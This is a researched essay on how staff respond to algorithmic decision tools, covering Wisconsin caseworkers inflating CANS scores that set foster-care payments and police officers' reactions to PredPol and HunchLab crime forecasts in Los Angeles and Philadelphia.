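ADMAPS is better at explaining why staff distrust a tool than at showing whether the tool works. Its percentages show how many people mentioned an effect, not how large it was, and it gives no guidance on how to weigh one heading against another. None of the nine headings covers whether decisions were accurate or what families thought of them, so a tool could do well on most headings and still be bad for children.

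Saxena and colleagues suggest applying the framework to courts and job centres. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) used it again in a two-year study of the same agency, drawing on 80 meetings and 20 interviews. They examined how the framework's three parts affected one another across the whole system. The interviewees' jobs and years of experience match those in the first study, so the follow-up adds detail but doesn't independently confirm its findings.

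### How a needs assessment came to set pay

The mandated pay tool is called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths, or CANS. John Lyons and the Praed Foundation created it to help the people responsible for a child share information and plan services. The caseworker rates 104 items, grouped into eight areas, from 0 to 3. Under the definitions published by the Wisconsin State Legislature, a 1 for a need means a history or concern, a 2 means a moderate special need and a 3 means an intensive one. For a strength, 0 means a "centerpiece strength" and 3 means none identified, so higher numbers always indicate more difficulty.

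Only ratings of 2 and 3 affect pay. Under the Wisconsin State Legislature's *Supplemental payments, exceptional payments, initial clothing allowance, and retainer fee*, the agency adds up the points for those ratings and works out the main part of the supplement as

points × dollar amount set by the state.

CANS is a simple scoring formula that doesn't use machine learning. The supplement is added to a basic payment, which in 2026 is between $452 and $586 a month for foster parents certified above the lowest level, depending on the child's age. The monthly total cannot exceed $2,000, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Understanding the Uniform Foster Care Rate* (2026).

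Suppose the state pays $40 a point (an invented figure). The foster parents of a ten-year-old with 20 points would receive $800 on top of the basic $495, or $1,295 a month. The agency has to repeat the assessment at least every six months. If the child has settled down and has only 10 points at the next assessment, the payment drops to $895.

Wisconsin planned the link to pay when it made CANS compulsory in 2011. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Summary of proposed rule* lists supplemental payments among eight uses for the tool, along with planning services, screening for mental-health problems and deciding what level of foster home a child needs. Saxena and colleagues describe the link as a new use for a tool designed for something else, which is true of CANS in general but not of Wisconsin's requirement.

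There are good arguments for paying by formula. Children with severe difficulties take more time and energy, and one supervisor said the agency needed a standard for paying the people who look after them. Without one, the most persistent foster parents might get the most money. Saxena and Guha report that policymakers also expected to save money, because better care would reduce children's needs and therefore the payments. Even at this agency, 12 of the 20 interviewees said a child's first CANS was the most useful because it established what care the child needed.

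The state enforces the requirement through software as well as law. According to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Foster Care Rate* (2021), the state's case-management system cannot add a supplement based on CANS until someone has approved an assessment for the child, and it then fills in the points automatically. Two data specialists said that the agency also based caseworkers' annual performance ratings partly on submitting CANS on time. This gave caseworkers a reason to finish the form quickly but not to fill it in accurately.

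### Why caseworkers raised the scores

The formula pays foster parents more when a child has more problems, so they lose money when the child gets better. One supervisor complained that foster parents who took children to therapy and helped them cope were then "punished because the kid's needs go down". CANS measures a child's behaviour and not the foster parents' effort, so the payment can unfairly fall when the child still takes just as much work. For example, a girl may be calm because her foster father drives her to therapy every week, and he has to keep doing it.

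Low pay can also lead to a child losing a foster home. Supervisors said that foster parents had given notice because they could not afford to continue, and there were too few good homes to replace them. Children who move repeatedly find it harder to form lasting relationships. A caseworker who feared another move could prevent it by changing a few ratings. Recording a possible concern (1) as a moderate need (2) could be enough, because a 2 adds to the payment and a 1 does not.

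CANS assesses behaviour over the previous 30 days, and some caseworkers knew things that it did not take into account. A consultant described a child who seemed fine for most of the year but became severely depressed every holiday season and needed care around the clock, so one foster parent had to stop working. Staff raised the child's scores in advance. Wisconsin's form has a section on adjustment to trauma, and anyone involved could ask for an early reassessment, but an assessment of recent behaviour would pick up the problem only after the foster parent had lost wages. Here, gaming the inputs worked like overriding the score based on good information that the tool lacked.

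Other cases are harder to defend. Saxena and Guha found that some foster parents took in several children, ran their homes like a business and exaggerated the children's bad behaviour. A supervisor said that if the last child had brought in $1,500, these parents would demand the same for the next one. The state expects the assessor to gather information from the child, the family and the child's care team as well as the foster parents. But fourteen interviewees said that caseworkers had time to interview only the foster parents, who gained from high ratings.

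Eighteen of the 20 interviewees were frustrated by the tool's inflexibility, and 16 said it left no room for heuristics. Seventeen readily called it the "rate-setting tool". Eighteen recognised that caseworkers were gaming it, and 10 said new caseworkers learned to do this from colleagues and experience. Eight saw nothing unethical or unsound in the resulting decisions because they felt this was just how the system worked.

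These figures show that gaming was widely known, but not how often it happened, because nobody compared the entries with independent assessments of the same children. Data specialists pointed to cases in which payments kept rising, which fits the interviews, although some of those children may really have got worse. The agency's staff may also have disliked a behaviour-based tool more than caseworkers elsewhere would, because the agency trains them to look for the effects of trauma. Saxena and Guha note that policies and practices vary between states, and they recommend similar studies in other places.

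Paying foster parents by points may have increased existing distortions. Saxena and Guha cite earlier research on CANS in which clinical therapists, who earned money from treating the problems they found, detected more needs than caseworkers. Caseworkers had an incentive to record fewer needs, since each one meant finding a service and booking appointments.

### Official exceptions and repair work

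Wisconsin has official ways to change a payment, although interviewees often described gaming as their only way to exercise discretion. An agency can add an exceptional payment to keep a child in a foster home instead of a more restrictive setting, keep siblings together, or help with transport to the child's old school. Foster parents can ask for a new decision at any time and appeal at a hearing if they still disagree, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Uniform Foster Care Rate*.

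One supervisor said these exceptional payments made gaming unnecessary. However, caseworkers needed a supervisor's approval, and busy staff rarely thought about requesting one until they were submitting a CANS due the next day. Falsely raising a few ratings was easier than using this official override. In practice, the formula was a hard mandate for the supplement but a soft one for the total payment. Making exceptional payments quicker to request might have reduced gaming without giving caseworkers more formal authority.

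CANS also determines what level of foster home a child needs, and Saxena and Guha found that here too staff altered scores when no suitable place was available. A child who needed a residential centre might go to a foster home that could not cope. The Wisconsin State Legislature lets an agency place a child in a lower-level home if it grants an exception and records the extra services and support it will provide. If staff change the score instead, the child appears to be in the right home, the agency has no mismatch to explain, and the state loses evidence that it has too few specialised places.

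On top of their usual caseloads, caseworkers collected data for CANS, dealt with foster parents unhappy with the result, adjusted the scores and looked for placements that the tool treated as available. Saxena and Guha call much of this "repair work", the extra labour needed to keep a process going when a tool disrupts it. The term is useful because an agency is unlikely to count this work when it estimates what a tool saves.

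It can also make falsification sound better than it is. The agency's programme director denied that staff were gaming CANS, because "that would mean we are gaming all policy". On this view, CANS is one more rule that street-level workers have to interpret and bend to help people. This is partly true, but unlike a generous interpretation of a rule, a false rating changes the facts on record by adding a problem the child may not have.

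CANS results also determined which services children received, and 12 interviewees recognised that inflated scores led to unnecessary services. A case manager described children in therapy being asked why they were sad when they weren't. The agency used CANS to track whether children's mental health was improving, which makes little sense if the ratings reflect what their foster parents need to earn. Saxena and Guha point out that child-welfare agencies now use such assessments to train predictive algorithms, so the false entries could affect decisions about other families.

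Gaming may still have helped some children by preventing a move. Neither study compared how long placements lasted with and without inflated scores, so it's impossible to say whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

### Three other tools at the same agency

Staff felt very differently about 7ei, short for Seven Essential Ingredients, which the agency had developed itself. At each meeting, the team discussed a case and scored it in seven areas, including the child's exposure to trauma, ability to regulate emotions, relationships and sense of purpose, as well as the caregivers' capacity to help. The scores tracked changes over time and did not determine any decision. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees appreciated the flexibility this gave them.

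It would be easy to conclude that workers dislike tools they are forced to use, but CANS and 7ei differed in several other ways.

| | CANS | 7ei |
|---|---|---|
| Who requires it | The state, by law | The agency |
| Who designed it | Outside experts, with changes by the state | The agency |
| Main use | Assessing needs, placement and pay | Planning help for a family |
| Who fills it in | A caseworker, usually after talking to foster parents | A team in a meeting |
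| Result | Points that determine a payment | Seven separate scores with no total |
| Effect on pay | Direct | None |
| Help for staff | Certification in the tool | Continuing training, specialist advice and meeting time |

Staff also had to complete 7ei as part of their job, and 11 of them said it added to a heavy workload. Thirteen were frustrated that 7ei had no legal standing while they still had to use CANS, so they don't seem to have objected to legal backing itself. General hostility to algorithms is also an unlikely explanation, because 17 interviewees didn't think of either tool as an algorithm until the interviewer prompted them.

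Staff had little reason to game 7ei, probably because no money was attached to it. Agency leaders had also decided not to combine the seven scores into one index because they believed people were more likely to manipulate a single number.

Some of the praise for 7ei may reflect the agency's investment in it. Staff may also have felt safer criticising the state's tool than their employer's, because their employer was cooperating with the researchers. Many staff believed that research had proved 7ei's benefits. Saxena and colleagues cite a study that found more stable placements among teams using it, but those teams also received special training and supervision, so the scoring itself may have contributed little.

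Two smaller tools help separate the effects of the mandate from those of money, because the state required both and neither affected pay. One, the Anti Sex-Trafficking tool, is a checklist for children over ten. If staff tick three "at-risk" indicators, or a single more serious one, they must refer the child to a specialist team, which takes over the case. Fifteen interviewees said the checklist missed important context. One case manager objected to referring a teenager whose long-term boyfriend had raised suspicions, because she knew the girl and had earned her trust. The specialist team also received many cases that did not need its help, which left it less time for those that did.

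There is good reason for the referral rule, since people who know a child well can still miss signs of exploitation. A supervisor with 19 years' experience said staff never thought about trafficking early in her career. Fourteen interviewees valued the checklist for teaching new colleagues what to look for, but did not want its result to be compulsory.

The Legal Permanency Status tool rates a child's placement as good, fair or poor and records what is delaying a permanent home. Staff did not have to act on the result. Sixteen interviewees were indifferent to how the agency used the tool, and in 35 of the 40 consultations, teams left it until the end. One consultant said that a placement could suddenly count as good because the court had set a hearing date, even if the case might take three more years.

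Staff therefore resented the two tools whose results they had to act on and were mostly indifferent to the legally required tool, whose results did not force them to act. They falsified scores mainly on the tool that controlled money and placements. A comparison of four tools at one agency can't establish causes, but it suggests that being bound by a result they think is wrong bothers workers more than having to fill in a form.

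### What gaming did to caseworkers' power

Gaming the score gave caseworkers some real authority over pay, though the state kept formal authority. They could use it to protect a placement or correct a payment that was clearly too low. But they often had to share this authority with foster parents, who could threaten to give notice when homes were scarce. A supervisor said case managers were under pressure to score children higher. When a caseworker raised a rating to satisfy a foster parent who wanted the usual $1,500, the rating reflected the foster parent's bargaining position more than the caseworker's judgement.

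Neither study found that gaming improved caseworkers' own pay or workloads, and the state still uses the formula. Open lobbying achieved more in at least one instance. At the state's 2011 hearings on the rule, agencies that license foster homes asked for a role in setting payments. They won the right to recommend changes and to help foster parents dispute an amount, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Report From Agency*. Gaming may also have weakened the case for further reform. The department acknowledges in a leaflet that raising a child costs more than the basic payment. If caseworkers inflate ratings to make up the difference, state records show children with severe needs instead of foster parents who are short of money.

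Some evidence also suggests that the tools could make experienced staff less important. Fourteen interviewees worried that caseworkers would treat an algorithm's result as a safe default. The programme director said that new recruits were recent graduates who were "happy to trust the machine". This resembles the prediction that a mandate makes workers easier to replace, but the director also said that new graduates were the only people available to hire. High turnover could explain that even if CANS had no effect.

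The influence caseworkers gained was fragile because it depended on nobody checking the ratings. Saxena and colleagues recommend building checks for gaming into such tools and avoiding designs that give people a reason to game them. If Wisconsin added the checks but kept the formula, caseworkers would lose their informal override, and foster parents would still lose money whenever a child in their care got better.

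## Patrol officers in Los Angeles and crime-forecast boxes

Unlike the Wisconsin caseworkers, who could change a result because they supplied the data behind it, patrol officers in Los Angeles had little influence over the crime forecasts their managers gave them, but they were largely free to decide whether to act on them. Between 2011 and 2020 the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used PredPol, a commercial program that forecast where property crimes were likely over the next 12 hours and marked each place as a box on a map. The department asked officers to spend their spare patrol time in the boxes. PredPol is an example of predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, so as to direct police work.

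### How PredPol chose its boxes

PredPol relied on the near-repeat idea that after a crime, the risk of another one nearby rises for a while. Its inventors borrowed the mathematics from earthquake research, where a large shock sets off aftershocks. Repeat crimes nearby may occur because the same group commits them or because something about the place makes it an easy target, according to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the record of an expert workshop. Burglars who found an unlocked gate on Monday might come back on Thursday.

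The program used the type, place and time of past crimes, but not arrests. In *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Purves, Davis and Gilbert quote Sean Malinowski of the LAPD as saying that some residents had feared a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which police attention led to arrests and the arrests led to more police attention. Leaving out arrests removes only part of this risk, because officers also write crime reports about incidents they come across on patrol. The remaining risk is probably small for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report themselves.

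The anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and the computer scientist George Mohler developed PredPol. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the model they tested in Los Angeles. For each box, it estimates

expected crimes per day = *μ* + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of *θ* × *ω* × e^(−*ωt*).

Here *μ* is the box's long-term crime rate and *t* is the number of days since each past crime. *θ* is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and *ω* controls how quickly the extra risk fades.

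Suppose a box has a long-term rate of 0.02 crimes a day, *θ* is 0.1 and *ω* is 0.2 (all invented figures). A burglary yesterday adds about 0.016, which nearly doubles the expected rate to 0.036. After a week, the burglary adds only about 0.005. The software was a fairly simple machine-learning model that re-estimated these values every day from the previous year's crimes. It then ranked all the boxes in a police division and put the top 20 on a map.

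Each box was about 500 feet by 500 feet, roughly a city block. In the trial, the program forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars. By 2019 the department used it only for the two vehicle crimes, and it drew on ten years of data to produce ten boxes at a time, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019) and the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

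### How binding the boxes were

Officers received a printed map at the start of each shift. During the trial, commanders encouraged them to use available time to "get in the box", but did not tell them what to do there or how long to stay. In *Big Data Surveillance*, the sociologist Sarah Brayne (2017) similarly found in her fieldwork that officers went to the boxes in the time left over from radio calls and arrests. The Inspector General describes the visits as "missions" to make the police highly visible, which sounds more like an order.

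Neither Brayne nor the Inspector General describes a minimum time officers had to spend in the boxes or a penalty for ignoring a box. On paper, then, PredPol was closer to advice than to a soft mandate. Individual captains could still press officers to comply, and the department counted the time officers spent in the boxes and called this time "dosage".

The Los Angeles Police Department eventually had three ways of counting the time officers spent in the boxes. Officers could enter one status code on the in-car computer when they arrived at a box and another when they left. PredPol's own software could calculate the time from an automatic vehicle locator, which reports a patrol car's position. A third system, made by the data company Palantir, combined locator data with officers' status codes. Dashboards totaled the hours for each of the city's police areas so managers could compare them.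 That gave area commanders a reason to want high totals, and perhaps to pressure their officers.

The trial's records suggest such pressure was weak or uneven. In Southwest Division, some patrol units logged nearly 10,000 minutes in the boxes over about eight months, while others logged fewer than 1,000. Part of the gap may be because some units worked fewer shifts or answered more calls, but there would probably have been less variation if the department had enforced a target.

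### What officers thought of the forecasts

Brayne observed or interviewed 75 people over two and a half years and did follow-up interviews with 31 of them. Most worked for the LAPD, in jobs from patrol to data analysis. She rode along in patrol cars and a helicopter, and also spoke to people at PredPol and Palantir. Some divisions adopted the new tools during her fieldwork, so she could watch the work change and ask people about it as it happened.

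Most patrol officers told Brayne some version of what one sergeant said on a ride-along: "I already know where the crime's at." They valued what they had learned from years in the same streets and did not think a map could add much. Brayne suggests that their attitude came partly from a fear of deskilling, that is, that the job would come to need less of the knowledge they had built up.

A captain described regularly arguing with officers who said they had worked an area for ten years and knew where the crime was. The captain would ask why, in that case, it was still there. This reply is less convincing than it sounds, because an officer may know exactly which car park thieves prefer and still be unable to stop them if radio calls keep sending her elsewhere.

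One supervisor gave a better reason to trust the software. Crime had fallen so far that a cluster now meant three or four crimes instead of ten or twelve, and people looking at a map could easily overreact to three burglaries that happened close together by chance.

Officers sometimes followed the forecasts. A sergeant driving back from the station with Brayne took a detour to a forecast box because he did not think of the area as bad and wanted to see what was going on there. This is one case, but it suggests that a forecast may be most useful to experienced officers when it surprises them.

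*How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021), an Intercept article about Brayne's later book, reports that officers relied on paper maps partly because the computers in their cars struggled to load an ordinary web browser. It also describes officers who gave a captain a Ouija board as a joke about how much he trusted the software.

### The dispute over vehicle tracking

On her first ride-along, Brayne was surprised to see an officer type in the car's location by hand. Every police unit had a locator that could report its position every five seconds. The officer said that the department had not turned the locators on because union representatives resisted.

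A union would understandably object to a record of a patrol car's every movement, because a manager could use it in a disciplinary case years later to show that the car arrived late or sat behind a restaurant for an hour. Los Angeles officers also had recent experience of having data collected about them. After a series of scandals, the LAPD operated from 2001 to 2009 under an agreement with the US Department of Justice that required, among other things, a computer system to identify risky behaviour by its employees.

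Some officers feel that predictive policing makes their experience count for nothing. Brayne treats the fear of surveillance as a separate reason for opposing it, and the two complaints call for different remedies. Letting officers help choose the boxes might resolve the first complaint, but it would not help officers who don't want managers to know where they are every five seconds. They would object just as much if a sergeant drew the boxes by hand.

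In Brayne's account, officers grumbled about the forecasts, while their union took action over the tracking and got results. This suggests the tracking was the more serious grievance, though the union would probably have fought the locators even without PredPol, since the locators had many other uses.

A department that wants to know whether its officers follow a forecast has to track them somehow, so it is hard to introduce forecasts without tracking. By 2017 the LAPD was collecting locator data on patrols in another program's crime zones, and by January 2019 PredPol's website listed the unit, time and duration of every visit to a box. The union had delayed the tracking by some years.

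### Foot-dragging, obfuscation and displaced discretion

Court staff reacted to algorithms in much the same way. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) compared a large urban police department with a medium-sized criminal court. Both institutions justified predictive algorithms as more objective and efficient than human judgement. Brayne and Christin found that resentment in both came from fears of deskilling and of closer surveillance by managers.

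They identified two forms of practical resistance. Foot-dragging means complying slowly or as little as possible. Data obfuscation means making records incomplete or hard to interpret, so that managers cannot easily see what workers are doing. Angèle Christin's earlier study of legal professionals and web journalists, *Algorithms in practice* (2017), also found foot-dragging, along with gaming and open criticism. Because journalists resisted too, the resistance probably comes more from professionals protecting control over their work than from anything specific to criminal justice.

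Obfuscation differs from gaming the inputs, as Wisconsin caseworkers did to change a payment. Los Angeles officers had little opportunity to game the inputs, because most of PredPol's data came from victims' reports. They could more easily ignore a box or leave a misleading record of their time. An officer might log a visit and drive straight on, or leave the log open while answering a call two miles away. The open log could just as well be due to forgetfulness, and the record would look the same either way.

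Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive technologies move discretion to parts of the organisation where fewer people can see it and hold anyone to account, rather than removing it. With PredPol, somebody had to decide which crimes to forecast and how many boxes to draw. Purves and colleagues point out that departments also choose when to consult such a program. A department can use it to divide officers among neighbourhoods, or divide them by other means and use the forecasts only to direct officers within each neighbourhood. They think the first option is more likely to send extra police to minority communities that have already been overpoliced. Residents can complain about a patrol officer who keeps stopping them, but most will never hear about settings chosen at headquarters.

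A score can also hide officers' discretion. Another LAPD program, Operation LASER, ranked people by points. In the version that Brayne studied, a person received five points for a gang affiliation, for instance, and one for every contact with the police. An officer told her that he might stop someone for jaywalking one day and for not using a turn signal the next, which added two points. The officer chose whom to stop, but his choices became part of a score that seemed to measure the person's risk, and a higher score made further stops more likely.

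### Who gained power

Patrol officers lost some say over their free time on shift, at least when a captain took the boxes seriously. They kept control over what they did in a box and, in practice, over whether they went there. Once the locators were on, officers also lost the privacy that had protected this freedom.

Managers gained an argument to use against officers who relied on experience, and later a detailed record of where patrol cars had been. But their own power was also limited. One captain told Brayne that predicting which people would commit crimes was "a civil liberties nightmare" and refused to do it, but his division adopted the practice after he left.

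Software companies gained influence over what the police thought they needed. At industry conferences, sellers often demonstrated a tool, usually in a military setting, and asked whether the police would like something similar. Brayne had expected police departments to explain their problems and ask for solutions, but this happened less often.

Crime analysts may have had the most to fear from PredPol, although they get less attention in the debate than patrol officers. Before PredPol, part of their job was choosing where to send patrols. This took each of the three analysts in the Los Angeles trial between an hour and a half and two hours a day, and the software did it automatically. In Autor and Thompson's terms, the software took over an expert task, which should make a job easier to enter and lower its pay. Mohler and colleagues saw automation as a way to make the analysts' work easier.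 None of these studies tracked pay, staffing or hiring standards for analysts or officers, so the effect on their bargaining position is unknown.

### The randomised trial

The best evidence on whether the forecasts worked comes from the trial that Mohler and colleagues ran in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, the program and an analyst separately chose 20 boxes for each shift. A random draw then decided which set the officers received. The maps looked the same, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days in total across the three divisions.

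| | Program's boxes | Analysts' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of target crimes that fell inside the boxes | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Boxes repeated the next day (Southwest Division) | 97% | 27% |
| Boxes repeated 30 days later (Southwest Division) | 62% | 3% |
| Estimated crimes prevented per 1,000 minutes of patrol | 0.98 | 0.47 (not statistically significant) |

The program's boxes captured about twice as much crime as the analysts' boxes did. Both sets captured a small share of crime, but they covered only 0.4 to 1.3 percent of each division. The analysts tended to focus on the locations of the latest crimes, while the program gave more weight to places with a long history of crime.

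These figures give some support to the officers who said they already knew where the crime was. If 97 percent of the boxes stayed the same from day to day, anyone who had worked the area for ten years would probably recognise most of them. But the analysts were also experienced and had maps and crime reports, and they did much worse than the program. Nobody asked patrol officers to draw their own boxes, so the trial cannot show whether they would have matched it.

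The effect on crime is less certain. Mohler and colleagues estimated that average levels of patrol in the program's boxes prevented 4.3 crimes a week in each division, a 7.4 percent reduction. That figure compares average patrol in the boxes with no patrol there, not crime on the program's days with crime on the analysts' days. In Foothill Division, 346 of the target crimes took place on the program's 62 days and 347 on the analysts' 62 days. One division is too small a sample to rule out a modest benefit. But across all three divisions, the difference between the program's and the analysts' estimated crimes prevented per minute was smaller than its standard error (a measure of how much it could vary by chance), so the trial did not establish that the program's boxes prevented more crime than the analysts' did.

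The estimate may also overstate how effective patrols were, because the researchers randomised the maps but not the time officers spent in the boxes. Officers have more free time when few calls come in, and crime may be low on those days anyway. This does not easily explain why the estimate was larger for the program's boxes, since the analysts' days had the same problem.

The researchers had a stake in the result because Mohler and Brantingham had co-founded PredPol and three of the other five authors sat on its board of advisers. The Inspector General cites a second study of the same experiment, which found no statistically significant difference in the proportion of arrested people who belonged to minorities.

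The trial measured patrol time from the officers' own entries on their in-car computers. Mohler and colleagues acknowledged that satellite tracking would be more precise.

### What the Inspector General found

In August 2018 the Board of Police Commissioners asked its Inspector General to review the LAPD's data-driven programs. The Intercept credits the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, with pushing for the review. The report came out in March 2019, more than seven years after officers first used the boxes.

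Palantir's dashboard and PredPol's own website gave very different figures for the time officers spent in PredPol boxes. Palantir's figures looked encouraging, with 28,264 hours in 2018, 41 percent more than in 2017, while vehicle crime had fallen by 3 percent. In the Devonshire area, Palantir's system recorded 3,877 hours and PredPol's recorded 901, while in Harbor Palantir's recorded 9 hours and PredPol's recorded 373.

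The Inspector General thought the most likely explanation was that Palantir's figures depended on officers entering a code when they reached a box and closing it when they left. An officer who forgot to enter the code would record too little time, and one who forgot to close it would record too much. The office gave up analysing the link between patrols and crime in more detail.

Automatic tracking had faults of its own. In January 2019 it recorded 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. The most visited box had 458 visits, and the one where officers spent the second-longest time had 189. Both contained police buildings, so the system had apparently counted officers' routine presence there as crime-prevention visits. It also recorded five visits of more than ten hours, but the officers' logs showed them answering calls and doing other work elsewhere for much of that time.

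About 74 percent of the visits lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted 30 seconds or less. The average was just over three minutes, compared with 20 minutes in the trial, when officers logged their own visits. An officer would log only a deliberate stop, while the locator also counted every police car that drove through on its way to somewhere else. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that officers had exaggerated or had lost interest since the trial. A 20-second visit could be foot-dragging, or it could be an officer who had never looked at the map.

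### Why poor records make the tool hard to judge

If crime does not fall after a department adopts a forecast, the forecast may be wrong, officers may not have gone to the forecast areas, or they may have gone and made no difference. The department could change the software in the first case, supervise its officers more closely in the second, or try other tactics in the third, but it cannot choose sensibly without knowing where the officers were.

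Any estimate of the program's benefit also depends on which records are used. Suppose that visits to the boxes in Devonshire prevented 100 crimes in 2018 (an invented figure). Officers would then have spent about 39 hours in the boxes per crime prevented according to Palantir's records, or nine according to PredPol's. A manager could judge the program a poor use of police time or quite a good one, depending on which count they used.

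More data of the same kind would not solve this, because the errors are unlikely to be random. Officers probably forget to close a log most often on hectic shifts, when crime may also be high, and those who dislike the program may not bother to record their visits. Either error could make patrols and crime appear linked when they are not, or hide a real link.

Bad records also make it impossible to assess the officers' judgement. Whether to allow overrides depends largely on how often they are correct, but the LAPD did not record overrides as such. An officer might skip a box because a call came in, she knew the thieves had moved three streets away, or she wanted a break. All three would look the same on the dashboard. So the department could neither fairly discipline officers for ignoring the forecasts nor learn from those who were right to ignore them. An experiment in Philadelphia avoided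 part of this problem by assigning cars to the predicted areas.

The Inspector General recommended that the LAPD sort out the conflicting figures, keep police buildings out of the boxes and look for independent evaluations of its programs. In October 2019 the Los Angeles Times reported that the department planned a new unit to oversee its data-driven strategies, along with periodic reports and more consultation with community groups. It also reported criticism that PredPol had not helped reduce crime and mostly provided information that patrol officers were already gathering, which is close to what the officers had told Brayne.

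### The end of the program

The LAPD ended its contract with PredPol in April 2020, citing financial constraints caused by the pandemic. This is slightly puzzling, because the Inspector General had found a year earlier that the company was providing the software for free. The terms may have changed since then, or the department may have meant indirect costs, such as maintaining the dashboard. Purves and colleagues note that the decision followed years of local resistance and national criticism about possible racial bias. The department did not cite the officers' objections, and it did not turn against forecasting in general. Its strategic plan for 2019 to 2021 listed "enhancing data-driven policing" first among its activities for reducing crime.

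## Patrol officers in Philadelphia and Europe

Officers in Los Angeles could skip a forecast box without disobeying an order. The Philadelphia Police Department tested a stricter arrangement in 2015 and early 2016. It assigned some patrol cars to forecast squares for the whole shift. Officers in other districts heard about the squares at roll call and could visit them if they had time.

### One forecast, different orders

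*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial and its results. The forecasts came from HunchLab, a machine-learning program made by the local company Azavea. HunchLab built several hundred decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and estimated how many crimes to expect in every 500-foot square of the city. Unlike PredPol, it could also use the distance to schools and bus stops, household income, rents, vacant housing and the day of the week.

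For each eight-hour shift, the program marked three squares in every police district. The researchers made it less accurate by requiring three squares even in districts with little crime and by agreeing to a small random element so that the same squares would not come up every day. Azavea had heard from another city that officers found it boring to keep returning to the same place.

The researchers left out the airport and the district with the least crime. They sorted the other 20 districts into groups of four with similar incomes, racial make-up and levels of serious crime, and randomly assigned each district in a group to a different arrangement. In the five control districts, officers patrolled as usual and had no access to the forecasts. In five others, officers heard about the squares at roll call and supervisors asked them to concentrate there when they could. Another five districts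 did the same and also dedicated a marked car to the squares. The last five dedicated an unmarked car, often with officers in plain clothes. The first phase covered property crime on summer day shifts. The researchers then randomly reassigned the districts for the second phase, which covered violent crime on winter evenings.

Informed officers, much like those in Los Angeles, had a full load of radio calls and a suggestion about how to use any spare time. Dedicated officers had to stay in the three squares as much as possible. They answered calls there but not elsewhere, unless a colleague asked for backup. The mandate covered where they worked, but they still decided how long to spend in each square and what to do there.

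Enforcement was weak. The city's cars had no automatic locators, so the researchers relied on observers who rode along on 101 shifts. Coverage of the target areas was at least 50 percent for only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour property-crime shift. Officers sometimes had to leave to process an arrest, and cars broke down.

### The crime results

Ratcliffe and colleagues counted crimes in the squares and in the ring of squares around them, because officers had to drive through neighbouring streets to get back to their own squares. The table compares each arrangement with the control districts.

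| Arrangement | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Officers informed at roll call | 11% higher | 56% higher |
| Informed, plus a dedicated marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |
| Informed, plus a dedicated unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 31 percent reduction is the most encouraging, but its 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 73 percent to an increase of 78 percent. Shifts with a reported property crime were also about 40 percent less common in the eight hours after the marked cars left (p = 0.07).

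The estimates are uncertain because very few crimes happened in such small areas. Across the five control districts, the target areas had 68 property crimes in three months of day shifts, or about one per district every seven shifts. They had 24 violent crimes in three months of evening shifts, or about one per district every 19 shifts. A few extra robberies could produce a large percentage increase, so the violent-crime figures are poor evidence that the patrols did harm.

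The property results fit the idea that a forecast helps only if officers are assigned to it, since informing them had no apparent benefit. But the marked-car districts also had more patrol time in the squares and a visible police car. Officers in unmarked cars were under the same restriction, with no apparent benefit. The trial also had no districts where a dedicated car went to places officers had chosen themselves, so it can't show whether the forecasts were better than the officers' own judgement.

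### What the assigned officers thought

A companion study by Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft*, uses the observers' notes from the same ride-alongs. The observers rode only in the dedicated cars, so the study covers reactions to the stricter arrangement and provides little evidence about officers who were merely informed.

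Officers complained most strongly about missed calls. One observer saw officers get angrier and curse the project with each radio call they could not attend. They felt they were leaving their share of the work to colleagues, who would perhaps face danger without help. The department had taken the marked cars and most of the officers from ordinary patrol without replacing them. A supervisor struggling to find a car and a crew said senior officers had promised cars and overtime, but "We still haven't seen any of that".

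Some of this anger came from poor communication. The rules let dedicated officers back up a colleague who asked for help, but early in the experiment officers did not clearly understand this, despite a briefing for commanders and two training videos. Better explanation could have removed that grievance without changing the forecasts. More staff might have helped too. One officer said everyone hated the project, but that it "wouldn't be so bad" if they had the people and cars they needed.

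Officers also doubted the forecasts. Two said that the program had not moved their square after a killing a block outside it. They knew that one shooting often leads to another nearby in retaliation, so this looked like an obvious mistake. Another complained that the program had dropped a square within two days of choosing it, and that a killing then happened there. The random element meant to prevent boredom may have caused some of these changes.

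Other objections were weaker. The same two officers complained that nearly identical squares had come up three nights in a row without any violence. But if even an unpatrolled target area has a violent crime only about once in 19 shifts, three quiet nights would usually follow an accurate forecast too. Patrols may also have deterred crimes in ways that the officers could not have seen. Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no case in which officers came across a predicted crime in progress, and they suspected that one or two such successes would not have changed many minds.

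Many officers thought that no computer could predict what people would do. Some wanted the researchers to ask street officers where the squares should go. Yet the department already had crime maps that used the same police data, and officers generally accepted them. A supervisor invited the researchers to look at the district's maps to see "where crime really happens". Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest this may be because officers could draw their own conclusions from the maps but had to go where the squares were. If so, officers objected more to losing initiative than to computers or data.

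Some officers approved. One who had worked in her district for years was surprised by how many of its streets she had never patrolled. Others liked having time to talk to residents, which they said produced useful intelligence. They had this time largely because little happened in the squares. The study does not report boredom as a theme, although Azavea had heard about that problem elsewhere.

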